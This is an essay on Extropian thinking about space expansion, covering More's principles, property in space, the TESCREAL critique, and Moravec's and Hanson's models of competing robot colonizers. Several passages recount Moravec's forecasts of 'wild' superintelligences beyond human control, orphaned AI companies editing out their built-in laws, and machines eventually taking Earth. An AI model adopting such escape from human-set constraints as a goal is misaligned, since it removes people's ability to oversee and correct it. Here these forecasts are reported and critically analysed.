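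Consent was the moral side of the same outlook. Extropians, in More's words, sought "neither to rule others nor to be ruled", and he rejected coercion even for the good of the person coerced. He also did not regard all growth as progress. When a member suggested in June 2000 that self-realization was a sufficient aim, More objected that it would include people who were excellent at "viciously destructive behavior" or who lived as parasites on others.

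### Matter that nobody owns

These beliefs give much less guidance about an asteroid than about a neighbour's house. In August 1996 More wrote that the order in a market consists of private property rights and price signals. An unclaimed asteroid has no owner and no price, so a market cannot allocate it until someone settles who owns it. The rule against coercion does not help much, because nobody is there to be coerced, so anyone who accepted only More's principles could take a whole empty star system without breaking them.

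Damien Sullivan, a list member at the California Institute of Technology, asked whether Extropians should recognize the claim of someone who sends loyal self-replicating probes to homestead all of Mars (Sullivan, 1997, *left anarchy, right anarchy, and space homesteading*). If they would, he asked, would they also recognize the claim if NASA, a government agency, did the same? If they rejected the first claim, they would probably have to say that nobody can own more than they can reasonably use, which Sullivan pointed out was a left-wing idea. He added that people might have to accept the claim in practice if the owner really controlled Mars, but then property would go to whoever had "the biggest muscle or gun".

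The usual libertarian answer was homesteading, in which a person acquires an unowned thing by working on it. In *Property Rights in Space*, the economist David Friedman, whose book *The Machinery of Freedom* was also among More's first ten, suggests that a similar rule might make sense for asteroids, giving each one to whoever lands on it, much as mining law does with claims. That is reasonable while landing is expensive. But with machines that copy themselves, landing on the ten-thousandth asteroid costs the owner almost nothing, and the rule rewards whoever releases the first machine. John Locke, who gave homesteading its classic defence, added that the taker must leave "enough, and as good" for others. A homesteader who kept claiming asteroids would eventually violate that condition within any region that colonists can reach.

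Eric Drexler had worked through the problem in the notes to *Engines of Creation*, yet another of More's first ten books. In July 2001 a list member, Hal Finney, reproduced the passage. As Finney quotes him, Drexler considered three rules:

- **First come, first served.** Someone with a suitable replicator could claim every unclaimed object in the universe as fast as the machines reached it. Drexler thought this had "little moral justification".
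- **Equal shares, with constant redistribution.** Some groups would keep multiplying. If 99% of people limited their families, the remaining 1% would grow until they absorbed almost everything, and everyone's share would fall to the minimum on which any group could reproduce.
- **Equal shares, once only.** Each person would receive a permanent, saleable share of space and provide for any descendants out of it. Drexler proposed 12 April 2011 as "Inheritance Day", fifty years after the first human spaceflight.

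So a book that More recommended to newcomers contained an argument very like Malthus's. It also included a selection effect, in which the people who multiply fastest come to matter most, however few they are at the start.

Finney doubted that the one-time division would hold. Economists can show that the initial allocation of property doesn't affect efficiency if people can trade freely afterwards, but this assumes that owners can enforce their rights. A homesteader living on a distant asteroid can chase off trespassers, but someone on Earth who holds the deed to it cannot. Hanson had made the more general point in December 1996 that property rights are worth little to colonists beyond the reach of any legal system.

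By May 2002 at least one member expected that force would decide who got the resources on Earth as well. When another member asked whether he wanted to abolish property rights and turn people's land into computronium, he answered that he was not proposing it, "but it seems rather unavoidable on the long run", because those with "more and bigger guns" would end up with the resources. The outcome he predicted is very different from More's voluntary exchange.

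### The charge that expansion was an ideology

Two decades later, critics argued that such forecasts had been ideology all along. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they regard as one family: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they ask why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence and trace the goal to values rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. In *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s, when the Extropians were its most visible part.

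The science writer Adam Becker, an astrophysicist by training, made a broader attack in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes the futures that technology billionaires promise, of superintelligence, immortality and empires in space, as an ideology of technological salvation. In his view, this ideology reduces human problems to technical ones, makes the endless growth of the billionaires' businesses look like a duty, and offers an escape from every limit, including death. Applied to the Extropians, the criticism is that they presented the future they wanted as the one that was coming.

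Most replies have been about the grouping. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label explains anything. Many effective altruists worry about advanced artificial intelligence without being transhumanists or Extropians. Some left-wing futurists complained that Gebru and Torres had ignored the progressive wing of each movement. Torres has answered that the label was never meant for everyone who fits one of the letters. This debate does not settle whether the Extropians mistook their wishes for predictions, and More's own texts are better evidence on that question.

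More's own writings support the critics in several places. In 1996 he wrote that the future "will bring" the settlement of the cosmos, in a document meant to state values. He described evolution as a climb towards "new peaks" that Extropians would continue, although in August of that year he agreed with a list member that biologists use "evolution" as a value-neutral term. He recommended "positive expectations" because they fuel action, but an expectation adopted for its effect on morale is poor evidence about the future. Becker's comparison with salvation also has some basis. *The Subculture*, a history of the Extropian scene in California, quotes More calling "expansion and transcendence" the "fountainhead of meaningfulness", in a passage about what could replace God.

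On other points the texts weaken the critics' case. More presented the Principles openly as values, and in 1998 he wrote that they were not "absolute truths". He also became less sure that space would be settled. In 1996 he wrote that the future "will bring" it, in 1998 that "we expect" it, and in 2003 only that it was "likely". More rejected the state compulsion on which the eugenic sterilization programmes depended, so the link to eugenics is weak on coercion. It is stronger when he ranks forms of life, as in his 1996 hope for evolution into "ever higher forms".

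The charge of wishful thinking fits the wider circle less well than it fits More. Sandberg told his fellow members that endless exponential growth was impossible, which few of them probably wanted to hear, and Drexler warned against a race he hoped to prevent. Even where wishful thinking produced a prediction, showing this removes a reason to trust the person who made it but does not test the prediction. How far a wave of colonists would get depends on speeds, costs and rivals.

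### What a stated value shows about other minds

The Principles are good evidence that some intelligent beings with a space programme want to spread through the universe, but very poor evidence of how common that desire is among such beings. The Extropians were a few hundred people who had chosen to join a movement with the motto "Upward and Outward!", and even they disagreed about whether to preserve Mars. They also had human reasons for wanting to expand, such as fear of death, dislike of being governed, and curiosity. A mind that evolved elsewhere, or that engineers designed, might have none of these.

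A few enthusiasts might be enough to fill the galaxy, even if everyone else stayed at home. They would need to be able to leave without anyone being able to stop them, and their descendants would have to keep wanting to expand for thousands of years. But More rewrote his own principles three times in eleven years. Hanson later argued that selection among the colonists would override whatever values they set out with, which would make More's principles largely irrelevant to the outcome.

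A prediction about minds in general therefore needs some pressure that acts on them whatever they value. Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* was on the same reading list, thought competition between machines that had to earn their living would provide that pressure.

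## Competition among machines: Moravec's robot civilizations

Hans Moravec's forecast of competition in space grew out of a forecast about jobs. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) begins with machines that clean houses and ends with planet-sized minds that redesign themselves. Moravec (1994) presented the essay as a paper at the Extropians' first conference.

### Why the companies leave Earth

Moravec expected robots to reason as well as people by about 2040 and then to take over all work, including management. Companies would continue without human staff. The law already allows a corporation to own property, sign contracts and go out of business when its money runs out. People would live from birth on a pension that governments funded by taxing the companies. Only people would vote, so tax would be a company's biggest expense, and most of its income would come from human customers who were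 hard to impress.

Voters would control the companies by building law into them. In Moravec's design, a powerful reasoning system makes a company's plans, while a much simpler set of modules determines which outcomes it pursues. Those modules could contain all of corporate law, including human rights and antitrust rules, and a company built this way would be "happy to die" to stay within the law.

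Ordinary goods would be too cheap to earn much, so each company would have to keep inventing new ones before its rivals did. That would take huge research projects, and voters would put high taxes on large, dangerous facilities on Earth. Space has plenty of sunlight, a vacuum that suits electronics, and thousands of asteroids that few people would mind losing. A company would launch a small "seed" that would land on an asteroid and use local material to grow into a research division. The division would send new designs home and receive market reports.

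In Moravec's scenario, some of the parent companies eventually fail. A division on an asteroid makes its own power and spare parts, so it keeps running after its owner goes bankrupt. Its built-in laws rarely apply, because they mostly concern people and taxes. It also keeps rewriting itself, with no voters to correct the result. Moravec called such a division "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" in an interview with Charles Platt for *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* article.

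Former humans join these divisions. Moravec worried that people who turned themselves into robots would have great power and no built-in laws, and might trample the planet by accident. He proposed that anyone who wanted to go beyond broad human limits should give up their vote, pension, police protection and right to live on Earth. In return they would get complete freedom in space and enough money for a homestead there. He called both the former humans and the former companies Exes.

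Several of these steps depend on policy. Voters who could make a company happy to die could also require its divisions to shut down when the parent failed, which would prevent most orphans. The former humans would be in space because of an exile rule that Moravec recommended. Still, a few escapes are enough for the argument to hold. A division that can grow from a seed can produce more seeds, and Moravec expected accidents and human malice to create an occasional rogue whatever the law required.

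### Why selection remains "the final arbiter"

Moravec compared life among the Exes to pond water under a microscope. Some would defend territory near the planets or among the comets, and others would leave for the stars. They would trade inventions, skills and whole personalities. Parasites would evolve, many from parts of larger beings. An Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be "eaten", meaning a neighbour would take its matter, energy and useful thoughts and reorganize them for its own purposes. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to people who waited too long on Earth before becoming Exes. Some of these latecomers would slip past the established Exes, like turtle hatchlings running to the sea under a flock of birds. Others would negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance.

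Exes would rarely breed. They would mostly rebuild themselves, and could make changes that no animal species could. Moravec's example was the radio, which went from vacuum tubes to transistors while keeping the same circuit design.

Moravec disagreed. He thought foresight would always be limited, and wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter." An Ex has to plan around neighbours that may be more complex than it is, so it cannot predict them well. It can test a new design on a prototype, but the test reveals only the problems that appear quickly. Some Exes will therefore make large mistakes, or too many small ones, and perish. The survivors will be those that happened to choose well.

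Moravec expected each Ex to respond by keeping a constitution of basic principles that it seldom altered, alongside a detailed design that it altered all the time. He described these constitutions as "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world". Now and then an Ex would change its constitution slightly or copy part of another's, and the more effective versions would gradually spread.

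Moravec named aggressiveness, fecundity, generosity, contentment and wanderlust as traits that probably had long-term consequences, but he left open which of them selection would favour. His account of selection therefore does not by itself imply that Exes will want to expand. If restless Exes die more often than contented ones, selection will favour contentment.

### Settlement first, then refinement

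Moravec's 1992 essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" divides growth into two phases. Robots first spread outward and turn raw matter into something useful. Later, as their territory grows and a smaller share of it is frontier, they compete by making better use of what they already hold.

Geometry supports the first half of this claim. Suppose robots settle a growing sphere whose outermost light-year is still undeveloped. That layer makes up 27% of the volume when the sphere's radius is 10 light-years, 3% at 100 light-years, and 0.3% at 1,000. Most robots would soon live in the interior, with neighbours on every side. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec compares the interior robots to white-collar workers and those at the edge to frontiersmen.

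In a later lecture, *The Senses Have no Future*, Moravec (1997) described both kinds of competition, a "boundless land rush" at the frontier and a "battle of wits" behind it. An interior robot cannot easily expand, so it has to "grow in place" by turning its limbs, sense organs and spare matter into computing elements and then shrinking those elements. It may still take over a neighbour by force or threats, by persuading the neighbour to merge, or by giving it useful information with a hidden slant. Eventually the interior becomes so capable that a second wave of conversion to pure computing overtakes the robots at the frontier, and the whole region expands at nearly the speed of light.

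Refinement has limits too. In the lecture, Moravec gave 10⁸⁶ bits as the most information the solar system could hold under Bekenstein's bound. That is 10³² times the 10⁵⁴ bits he had assumed in his city calculation, a difference of about 106 doublings. Moravec reported that computers in the 1990s were doubling in capacity every year, and at that rate refinement would reach the limit in little more than a century. At one doubling per century, it would take about 10,600 years. Once it reached the limit, an interior robot could add storage only by acquiring someone else's matter.

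In the 1992 essay, the inhabitants of the interior compete mostly through a market, where they buy memory and computing time with what they earn. Some convert raw matter into computers, and others sell inventions, arrange deals, run banks or make art. Those that cannot cover their costs shrink and disappear, or merge with others. Moravec compares the inhabitants to present-day corporations.

Moravec expected uploaded humans to do badly in this market. A human mind needs a simulated body and surroundings, so it has to exchange data through imaginary objects, such as gold coins that stand for account entries. Translating everything twice is slow and expensive. An upload could save money by simulating only the details it notices, and then by replacing some of its inner mental processes with programs bought from artificial minds. Each step would make financial sense, so competition could turn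 an upload, without killing it, into a mind that "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

### From *Mind Children* to *Robot*

In the 1980s, Moravec had been less sure of the role of selection. In *After Life*, a magazine-length adaptation of his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) expected intelligent machines to let culture "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots". In the book, he had said that the "genetic takeover" would be complete once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. The article ends with a single supercivilization that combines all the life of the solar system, spreads outward and turns "nonlife into mind". If it met another supercivilization, the two might negotiate a merger.

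The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Darwinian evolution combines blind variation with the elimination of whatever works badly. *After Life* is mostly about escaping blind variation, since designers, unlike mutations, can aim at a goal. By 1993 Moravec was stressing that designers still make mistakes and that those mistakes can still be fatal. But he had also replaced one cooperative civilization with many rivals, and without that change no machine in his scenario would be eaten by another.

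Tom Easton (1997) explained in *Moravec's Mind Age* that Bantam was to publish Moravec's next book in 1994 but cancelled it. Easton had shelved this review, which Eugene Leitl forwarded to the Extropians' list. Oxford University Press published a successor, *ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998), which is often dated 1999. In his synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec distinguishes "tame" superintelligences, which people could induce to look after them for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human control. He thought the future belonged to the wild ones. He describes robots spreading through space in a colonizing wave, then disappearing into the "increasingly pure thinking stuff" behind it. The last chapter, "Mind Fire", is named after a fire of thought that burns across the universe until purposes and interpretations matter more than physical law. This is much more speculative than the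 economics of the earlier chapters, and Moravec admitted that his tools for seeing so far ahead were "totally inadequate".

Earth's prospects are poor in most of these versions. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec reserved the planet for unmodified humans and suggested that companies might defend it against Exes. Two years later he told Platt that the machines in space would eventually want Earth for themselves and that humanity would not last long, although the takeover would be "swift and painless". In the 1997 lecture, the robots that guard Earth cannot stop a wave that converts the matter they are made of. The wave also catches starships that left early.

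Moravec did not regard this as a disaster. He considered the robots humanity's children, and he expected them to recreate the human past in detailed simulations because doing so would take very little of their resources and they would be curious about their origins. But the robots might not want to run such simulations even if they easily could, so his prediction relied on the tastes of minds that he had described as almost impossible to imagine.

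### How much the restraints restrain

Moravec told Platt that war would be rare because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Exes with superhuman foresight would settle most disputes through compromise, joint ventures or mergers. Reputation would also help. A person can keep up relationships with about two hundred people, he wrote, but an Ex could remember the conduct of billions, so a cheat would struggle to find partners.

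The point about wasted energy applies best when two Exes are evenly matched, because each risks a great deal by attacking and both may end up too weak to resist a third. An attacker loses much less by fighting an Ex that has fallen far behind, since the weaker Ex can do little damage and the fight may end before anyone else can take advantage. This restraint therefore gives the least protection to the Exes that Moravec expected their neighbours to eat, so the others have a strong reason to keep up.

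Reputation similarly protects an Ex whose other partners would object to its disappearance, but a backward hermit on a comet may have no partners. News also travels no faster than light. Reports of a slow colony ship's conduct would arrive before the ship, but Moravec's final wave moves "as fast as any warning message", so its victims would have no time to learn what it had done elsewhere.

Moravec's other safeguards were legal. Built-in police clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against an outlaw, by refusing to deal with it or by force if necessary. Antitrust clauses would split up companies that grew too large. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and said the system seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec replied. He thought designing the laws well would be the most important thing humanity ever did. But even well-designed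 laws would bind only the companies that still had them built in, and an orphaned division could edit its own.

### Selection among a few immortals

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that their differences persist over time, and that those differences are linked to success. Differences usually persist through breeding, but they also persist when an Ex survives and grows while keeping the same constitution.

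Suppose that two Exes each start with an asteroid of a trillion kilograms, and that one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%. After a thousand years, the faster one has slightly more than the mass of Earth, and the slower one has less than half the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. The faster one is now 17,000 times as large, so its constitution governs nearly all the matter the two own. This selection effect requires no births or deaths. The slower Ex has suffered no harm and is 400 million times its original size. Unequal growth can explain which Ex owns most of the matter, but it does not by itself cause one Ex to consume another.

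Selection is also less reliable in small groups, because luck matters more. A standard model from population genetics, the Moran process, shows by how much. A population stays at N members. Each time one dies at random, a copy of another takes its place, and a member with a better constitution is r times as likely as the rest to supply the copy. The chance that one such member's constitution eventually takes over the whole population is

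(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ).

For a 1% advantage, r is 1.01. In a population of ten, the better constitution then has a 10.5% chance of taking over, compared with 10% for one with no advantage. In a population of a million, its chance is about 1%, roughly ten thousand times what it would be without the advantage. A large advantage makes a big difference even in a small population. If r is 2, the better constitution has about a 50% chance of taking over a population of ten.

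Moravec expected constitutions to change rarely and slightly, which is when selection most needs a large population. He imagined a great many Exes at the start, but their number falls whenever one merges with or consumes another. To maintain the population that selection needs, Exes would have to divide into new entities as fast as they were lost.

Moravec could reply that selection also acts on ideas. Exes trade designs and copy parts of one another's constitutions, and a single large Ex might contain billions of competing programs, so there would be plenty of variety even among ten owners. But an idea might spread widely and still make its hosts worse at holding territory. In the 1997 lecture, he granted that a "merely convincing" idea could spread at the speed of light just as a good one could.

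New variation may also be scarce. An animal cannot prevent copying errors in its genes, but an Ex could avoid almost all accidental change by keeping several copies of its constitution and correcting any that differed. Selection would still act on the first Exes, which would have many different origins and aims. After that, further evolution would depend on whether the survivors chose to change.

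### Whether foresight could end the process

Moravec was right that no Ex could predict everything, but an Ex might not need to. It could keep backups in distant places, avoid irreversible experiments, and copy only designs that had long worked elsewhere.

An Ex's chance of long-term survival depends largely on whether its risk of destruction keeps falling. If the risk stays at 1% per century, the Ex has about a 2 in 10⁴⁴ chance of surviving a million years. If the risk starts at 1% but halves every century, the risks add up to only about 2%, and the Ex has a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely. An Ex that learned quickly enough could therefore escape selection by death without ever becoming perfectly safe.

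An isolated Ex might well achieve this, because storms and asteroid impacts do not improve in response to better defences. Among rivals, who do improve, the risk may stay at 1% however intelligent everyone becomes if every advance in defence leads to an advance in attack. Moravec's "final arbiter" argument is therefore most convincing for hostile neighbours of similar ability. It is much less convincing for Exes that are far apart or that have found a way to stop threatening one another, which foresight would give them a reason to look for.

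### Competition or missing law

The orphaned divisions weaken the claim that Exes must keep up or disappear. Such a division has failed commercially, losing its customers and its income, but it survives because it owns its asteroid, collects its own sunlight and owes nobody anything. An Ex in that position could fall behind forever and still survive, provided the others left it alone.

Moravec's retired humans are in the same situation. They cannot compete with robots at anything, yet they live in comfort among fiercely competing robots for as long as the law protects their pensions. Uncompetitive Exes in space face the same rivalry and get eaten, and the main difference is that someone on Earth enforces the humans' claims.

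The market in the 1992 essay is between the two. Its inhabitants have to pay for memory and computing time, so a poor one can lose everything without any violence. But this happens only if it rents what it needs or has expenses that its own property can't cover. A mind that owned its hardware and power supply outright could stop earning and still exist. The danger of being "eaten" therefore comes mostly from the lack of secure property, though competition gives others the motive and the means.

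Secure property would not remove the danger completely. Moravec expected companies on Earth to steer their human customers like "adults redirecting toddlers", and interior robots to win territory with attractive promises. A much cleverer neighbour might talk an Ex into signing away everything it owned. Laws against theft would not prevent this, and judges would have to understand the offer to decide whether it was fraud.

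At the frontier, most of these difficulties disappear. An Ex that reaches an empty star system can grow without consuming others, so property rights don't stand in its way. It can dominate the region even if its slower rivals survive, because it only has to arrive first. Moravec called this a land rush but did not work out who would win it.

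## The fastest colonizers: Hanson's argument at the leading edge

Robin Hanson concluded that the colonists with the highest average speed, counting the time they spent at each stop, would win the race to colonize space, and that after enough stops only such colonists would remain at the front. The argument depends on how much the first colonists' descendants differ, how many times they stop, and whether anyone can hold them back, but not on what the first colonists want.

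### How Hanson came to the argument

The idea grew out of discussions on the Extropians' list about what selection does to values. In September 1996 Dan Clemmensen suggested that a superintelligence might use up its own star system and never leave, because the return on sending mass to another star would take too long to arrive. Hanson answered that "too long" depends on an agent's discount rate, which is how much less it values a return for each year of delay, and that competition selects discount rates too. In a growing economy, most of the wealth ends up with the agents whose discount rates best match the possible growth. When growth in the solar system stops, more patient agents gain ground, until travel to another star looks like a good investment. Clemmensen replied that each system might hold a single superintelligence, and all of them might decide against travel. Hanson asked what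 could make so many minds agree to ignore the distant future, since selection favours minds that take it into account.

The following April, in *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) recommended two economics papers as guides to what our descendants would want. In one of them, *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, Hansson and Stuart (1990) treated preferences as a product of natural selection. In their model's equilibrium, everyone has the preferences with the highest biological fitness, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. The other paper, by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, found that selection among investors favours those who are patient, fairly cautious and accurate in their beliefs. Hanson inferred that the future might belong to "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs by the rules of probability) rather than to the reckless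 young men of science fiction.

Sandberg replied the next day that selection would favour different traits in different places. Careful planners might do well in the core, where someone already controls all the matter. Near the edge, rapid growth would be the better strategy, and the inhabitants would be intent on expanding "because their ancestors were the most expansive". That clause contains most of the argument that Hanson later formalised.

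Carl Feynman's remark prompted Hanson's model, "Burning the Cosmic Commons". Hanson posted a first version on 17 March 1998 and dated the fuller paper 1 July. In *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) told the list that the planetary science journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper. Nine years later he still cited it as a working paper.

Hanson also wanted to correct what he saw as an imbalance in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Researchers had applied careful astronomy, biology and engineering to the subject, but they relied mostly on astronomers' intuitions about how advanced societies would behave. Some felt that life always fills every available niche, while others, including Carl Sagan and William Newman, felt that mature civilizations would have outgrown expansion. These intuitions largely determined how full each group expected the galaxy to be.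 Hanson hoped that formal economics would at least clarify which assumptions led to which conclusions.

In *The Great Filter*, an essay from September 1998, Hanson cited Hansson and Stuart for the claim that competition among colonists favours the fastest feasible growth. But their model describes a population that has already filled its environment, where selection favours preferences suited to living at its limits. While empty stars remain, a colonist's share of the future depends on reaching them first, so Hanson needed a model that included distance and speed.

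### What the model assumes

In the model, colonists spread by self-replicating probes, which Hanson calls seeds. A seed lands at an oasis, such as a star system, builds up its resources there, and launches more seeds towards oases farther out. Hanson later wrote that a seed might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. His conclusion about the front rests on five premises:

- Colonists' values differ, or change from one generation to the next.
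- Each colony is free to act on its own values.
- Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to land owns the place.
- Technology no longer improves.
- The wave has been travelling long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

Hanson did not present these as the only reasonable assumptions. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) restated the argument for general readers with a longer list of assumptions. He gave at least a 5% chance that these assumptions together would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. Those odds are modest, though people often cite the theory as if it described the default future.

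A colony's freedom depends mainly on distance. Hanson pointed out in 1997 that if the core and the edge could make contracts, wealth should grow at the same rate in both. If the edge offered more good investments than the core, investors in the core would fund colonization there and receive the payoffs. Sandberg doubted that contracts would work over light-years, because the colonists would have moved on by the time a message reached them. That is a good reason to expect little supervision, but a colony's founders could write their wishes into the seed before it left, so they wouldn't need to send a message.

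By 2008 Hanson was giving more weight to this kind of control. He granted that if a stable central government kept every colonist to one standard personality for a million years, that personality would determine the pace of colonization. The crucial period would begin when competitive colonization first became possible. While the home system was still growing or innovating quickly, it could send richer and more advanced fleets to overrun any colonists who broke away, but this would become harder as its growth slowed. Once enough colonists with different personalities were far enough out and moving fast enough, no threat or reward from the centre could change what happened at the front. The premise therefore holds unless the founders establish control early and keep it everywhere, so that not even a few fast groups get away.

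The absence of property rights follows from the same distances. Seeds at the front move at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so Hanson thought that enforcement would be especially difficult there. Wei Dai objected that neighbouring colonists might do the enforcing. Hanson replied that one attraction of the premise was that selection alone would predict behaviour and values, whereas with property rights he would need to know what the colonists wanted. This makes the model easier to solve, but it is not evidence that the premise is true. Hanson also assumed that colonists could defend an occupied oasis with few resources. If conquest were easy, they would have to devote more resources to defence, and the fastest travellers might not keep what they reached.

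The premise of fixed technology is fairly easy to defend, although it sounds the least plausible. When the writer Damien Broderick questioned it in October 2000, Hanson answered that physics must set limits, and that even at the current rate of progress people should come very close to them within a thousand years. A wave takes far longer than that to cross the galaxy. He added that the model would still work if inventors near the centre broadcast their discoveries outward, or if small improvements turned up at random throughout the wave.

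Broadcasting a discovery helps colonists at the front only if the signal reaches them in reasonable time. If someone at the centre makes a discovery 10,000 years after the first launch, the signal takes about 7,900 years to reach a front moving at 0.44 times the speed of light, but 990,000 years to reach one moving at 0.99 times the speed of light. Colonists in a very fast wave would therefore have to rely on what they brought with them or discovered themselves. One group could then get far ahead of the rest through a single large, lucky breakthrough.

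The other two premises, variation in values and enough time for selection, are harder to assess because whether they hold depends on how far seeds fly and how long colonies wait.

### Why the front has no surplus

Let x be the distance a seed flies between oases, v its speed, and T the time from one landing to the next. The flight takes x/v, so the colony has spent s = T − x/v at its oasis before launching. By then it has gathered resources R(s), after paying for its launching equipment. Each seed costs C, so the colony launches N = R/C of them. If A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight, the average number of survivors per colony is

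G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A).

The resources a seed requires depend on its speed and hardness, meaning how well it withstands dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns. The number of seeds needed for one to survive depends on hardness and distance, and in Hanson's general version also on speed. At the very front nearly every oasis is still empty, so a seed that survives the flight will find somewhere to land.

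Suppose that colonists at the front regularly produce more than one surviving seed each, so that G is greater than 1. Some of them could launch slightly earlier, or send their seeds slightly farther. They would have fewer surviving offspring than before but still more than one each, and with every generation their line would pull farther ahead. Eventually their descendants would fill the oases out there, and the old front would no longer be the front. This stops only when nobody has a surplus left to exchange for speed. A stable leading edge therefore has the strategy that solves

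maximize x/T subject to G = 1.

On average, then, exactly one seed from each colony survives to found another, so enormous growth at the oases is offset by enormous losses between them. Hanson compared this to plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds for each one that grows up to scatter its own.

Selection maximizes average speed, which may conflict with efficient use of mass and energy. Robert Bradbury argued that colonists would take their time dismantling brown dwarfs, dim objects too small to shine as stars, because brown dwarfs are so common. Hanson replied that this might yield the most mass, or use the least energy per tonne, but was very unlikely to give the fastest sustainable speed.

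The one-survivor rule is exact only for a flat front. A spherical front has more oases to fill as it expands, so each colony needs slightly more than one successor on average. With flights of 100 light-years, that average is about 1.21 when the sphere is 1,000 light-years in radius and 1.02 when it is 10,000, so the correction soon becomes unimportant. Hanson noted in 2008 that the need for extra successors would make colonists in a round wave go a little slower.

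### Hard seeds and late departures

Hardness is extremely valuable at the front. Suppose that every light-year of flight destroys the same fraction of the remaining seeds, which Hanson calls constant mortality, and that a plain seed has one chance in a trillion of completing its journey. Its chance of completing half the journey is then one in a million. A seed twice as hard faces the same risk over the whole journey as a plain seed does over half, so its chance of arriving is also one in a million. As Hanson put it, a trillion plain seeds are worth a million seeds that are twice as penetrating, and those are worth a thousand that are twice as penetrating again. A safer route that halved the losses per light-year would be worth as much as doubling a seed's hardness.

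Constant mortality also gives a simple rule for when to leave. If L is the distance over which the number of surviving seeds falls to 1/e, or about 37%, then A = e^(x/L). With G = 1, a colony that launches N seeds can send them a distance of x = L ln N. Writing w for the speed of the wave, the time it takes to advance one light-year is

1/w = 1/v + s / (L ln N).

The first term is time in flight and the second is time at the oasis. For a given kind of seed, only the second depends on how long the colony waits, and it is smallest when (ln N)/s is largest. That ratio is the colony's average growth rate since landing, from one seed to N. The average rises while the current growth rate is above it and falls once the current rate drops below it, so the best time to leave is when the current rate has slowed to the average. A colony whose growth rate was still rising would always gain by waiting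 a little longer.

Hanson thought this might apply to the start of the process too. If the earliest colonists behave roughly like those at the front, they should not leave the solar system in earnest until growth there slows down. In his 2008 account, human population doubled about once every thousand years after the invention of farming, and the economy has doubled about every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth has been speeding up for most of history, so on this argument the fastest colonizers would start late.

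The same colonists can be extremely patient. Hanson showed that in a steady wave they do not discount an investment whose returns keep up with the front, and discount only returns that fall behind it. This fits his earlier expectation that selection would favour patience, even though these colonists would look very hurried to anyone they passed.

### A worked example

Hanson's paper contains no numerical example. The following one is an illustration that is not his, with values that make the arithmetic easy. Let

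R = (s/τ)^k and A = e^(x/L), with C = 1, k = 10, τ = 10 years, L = 10 light-years and v = 0.5c,

where c is the speed of light. A colony can then build one seed after 10 years and 1,024 after 20. Its growth slows all the time, from 100% a year in year 10 to 10% a year in year 100. About 37% of the seeds in flight survive each 10 light-years.

Setting G = 1 gives (s/10)^10 = e^(x/10), so x = 100 ln(s/10). The wave's time per light-year is therefore

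1/w = 2 + s / (100 ln(s/10)).

This is smallest when ln(s/10) = 1. The best stay is thus eτ, or about 27 years, and the seeds fly 100 light-years.

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance each seed flies (light-years) | Speed of the wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 58 | 41 | 0.422c |
| 20 | 1,024 | 69 | 0.437c |
| 27.2 | 22,000 | 100 | 0.440c |
| 40 | 1.05 million | 139 | 0.437c |
| 100 | 10 billion | 230 | 0.411c |

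The colony that waits a century is rich enough to send out about 450,000 times as many seeds as the one that leaves after 27 years, and each seed flies more than twice as far. But the extra distance does not make up for the extra 73 years, and after 10,000 years the descendants of the colony that waited are about 290 light-years behind. Leaving too early also slows expansion, because a colony that leaves after 15 years has so few seeds that it must aim for much nearer stars.

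All of these waves move more slowly than the seeds, which fly at 0.5c. In the fastest strategy, a generation takes 227 years, and the seeds are in flight for 200 of them.

In the same example, if the stay and distance are unchanged, 148 seeds that are twice as hard achieve as much as 22,000 ordinary ones, so colonists could put 148 times the resources into each. If they also stay twice as long and travel twice as far to suit the harder seeds, they can put up to 1,024 times the resources into each without losing speed.

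If each colony at the front has an average of one surviving seed, and seeds fail independently, about 37% of those colonies have no successor. A line that starts with one colony has only about a 0.2% chance of lasting a thousand generations. The front persists because it is wide and lucky seeds from just behind it sometimes jump ahead. Luck therefore partly determines which colonists are at the front at any time, even if they all use nearly the same strategy.

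### Whether colonists' values vary enough

Hanson based his case for variety partly on the mailing list. If so small a group wanted such different futures, he argued in 1996, then some of a whole star system's population would surely value exploration for its own sake. A few would be enough, because a rare type that moves faster than the rest finds empty oases ahead of it and doesn't have to displace anyone.

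Hanson's 2008 essay says the approach needs enough variation in personality, enough stability of personality across generations, and enough generations. The first two can conflict. Machines must make some errors in copying their instructions for faster strategies to arise by mutation, but if they make too many, good strategies do not last. In April 1998, Hanson admitted that it was unclear how much mutation such colonists would have. In October 2000, Hanson guessed that differences would come mainly from the place where colonization began, which would send out several waves at different speeds, and less from changes among colonists at the front.

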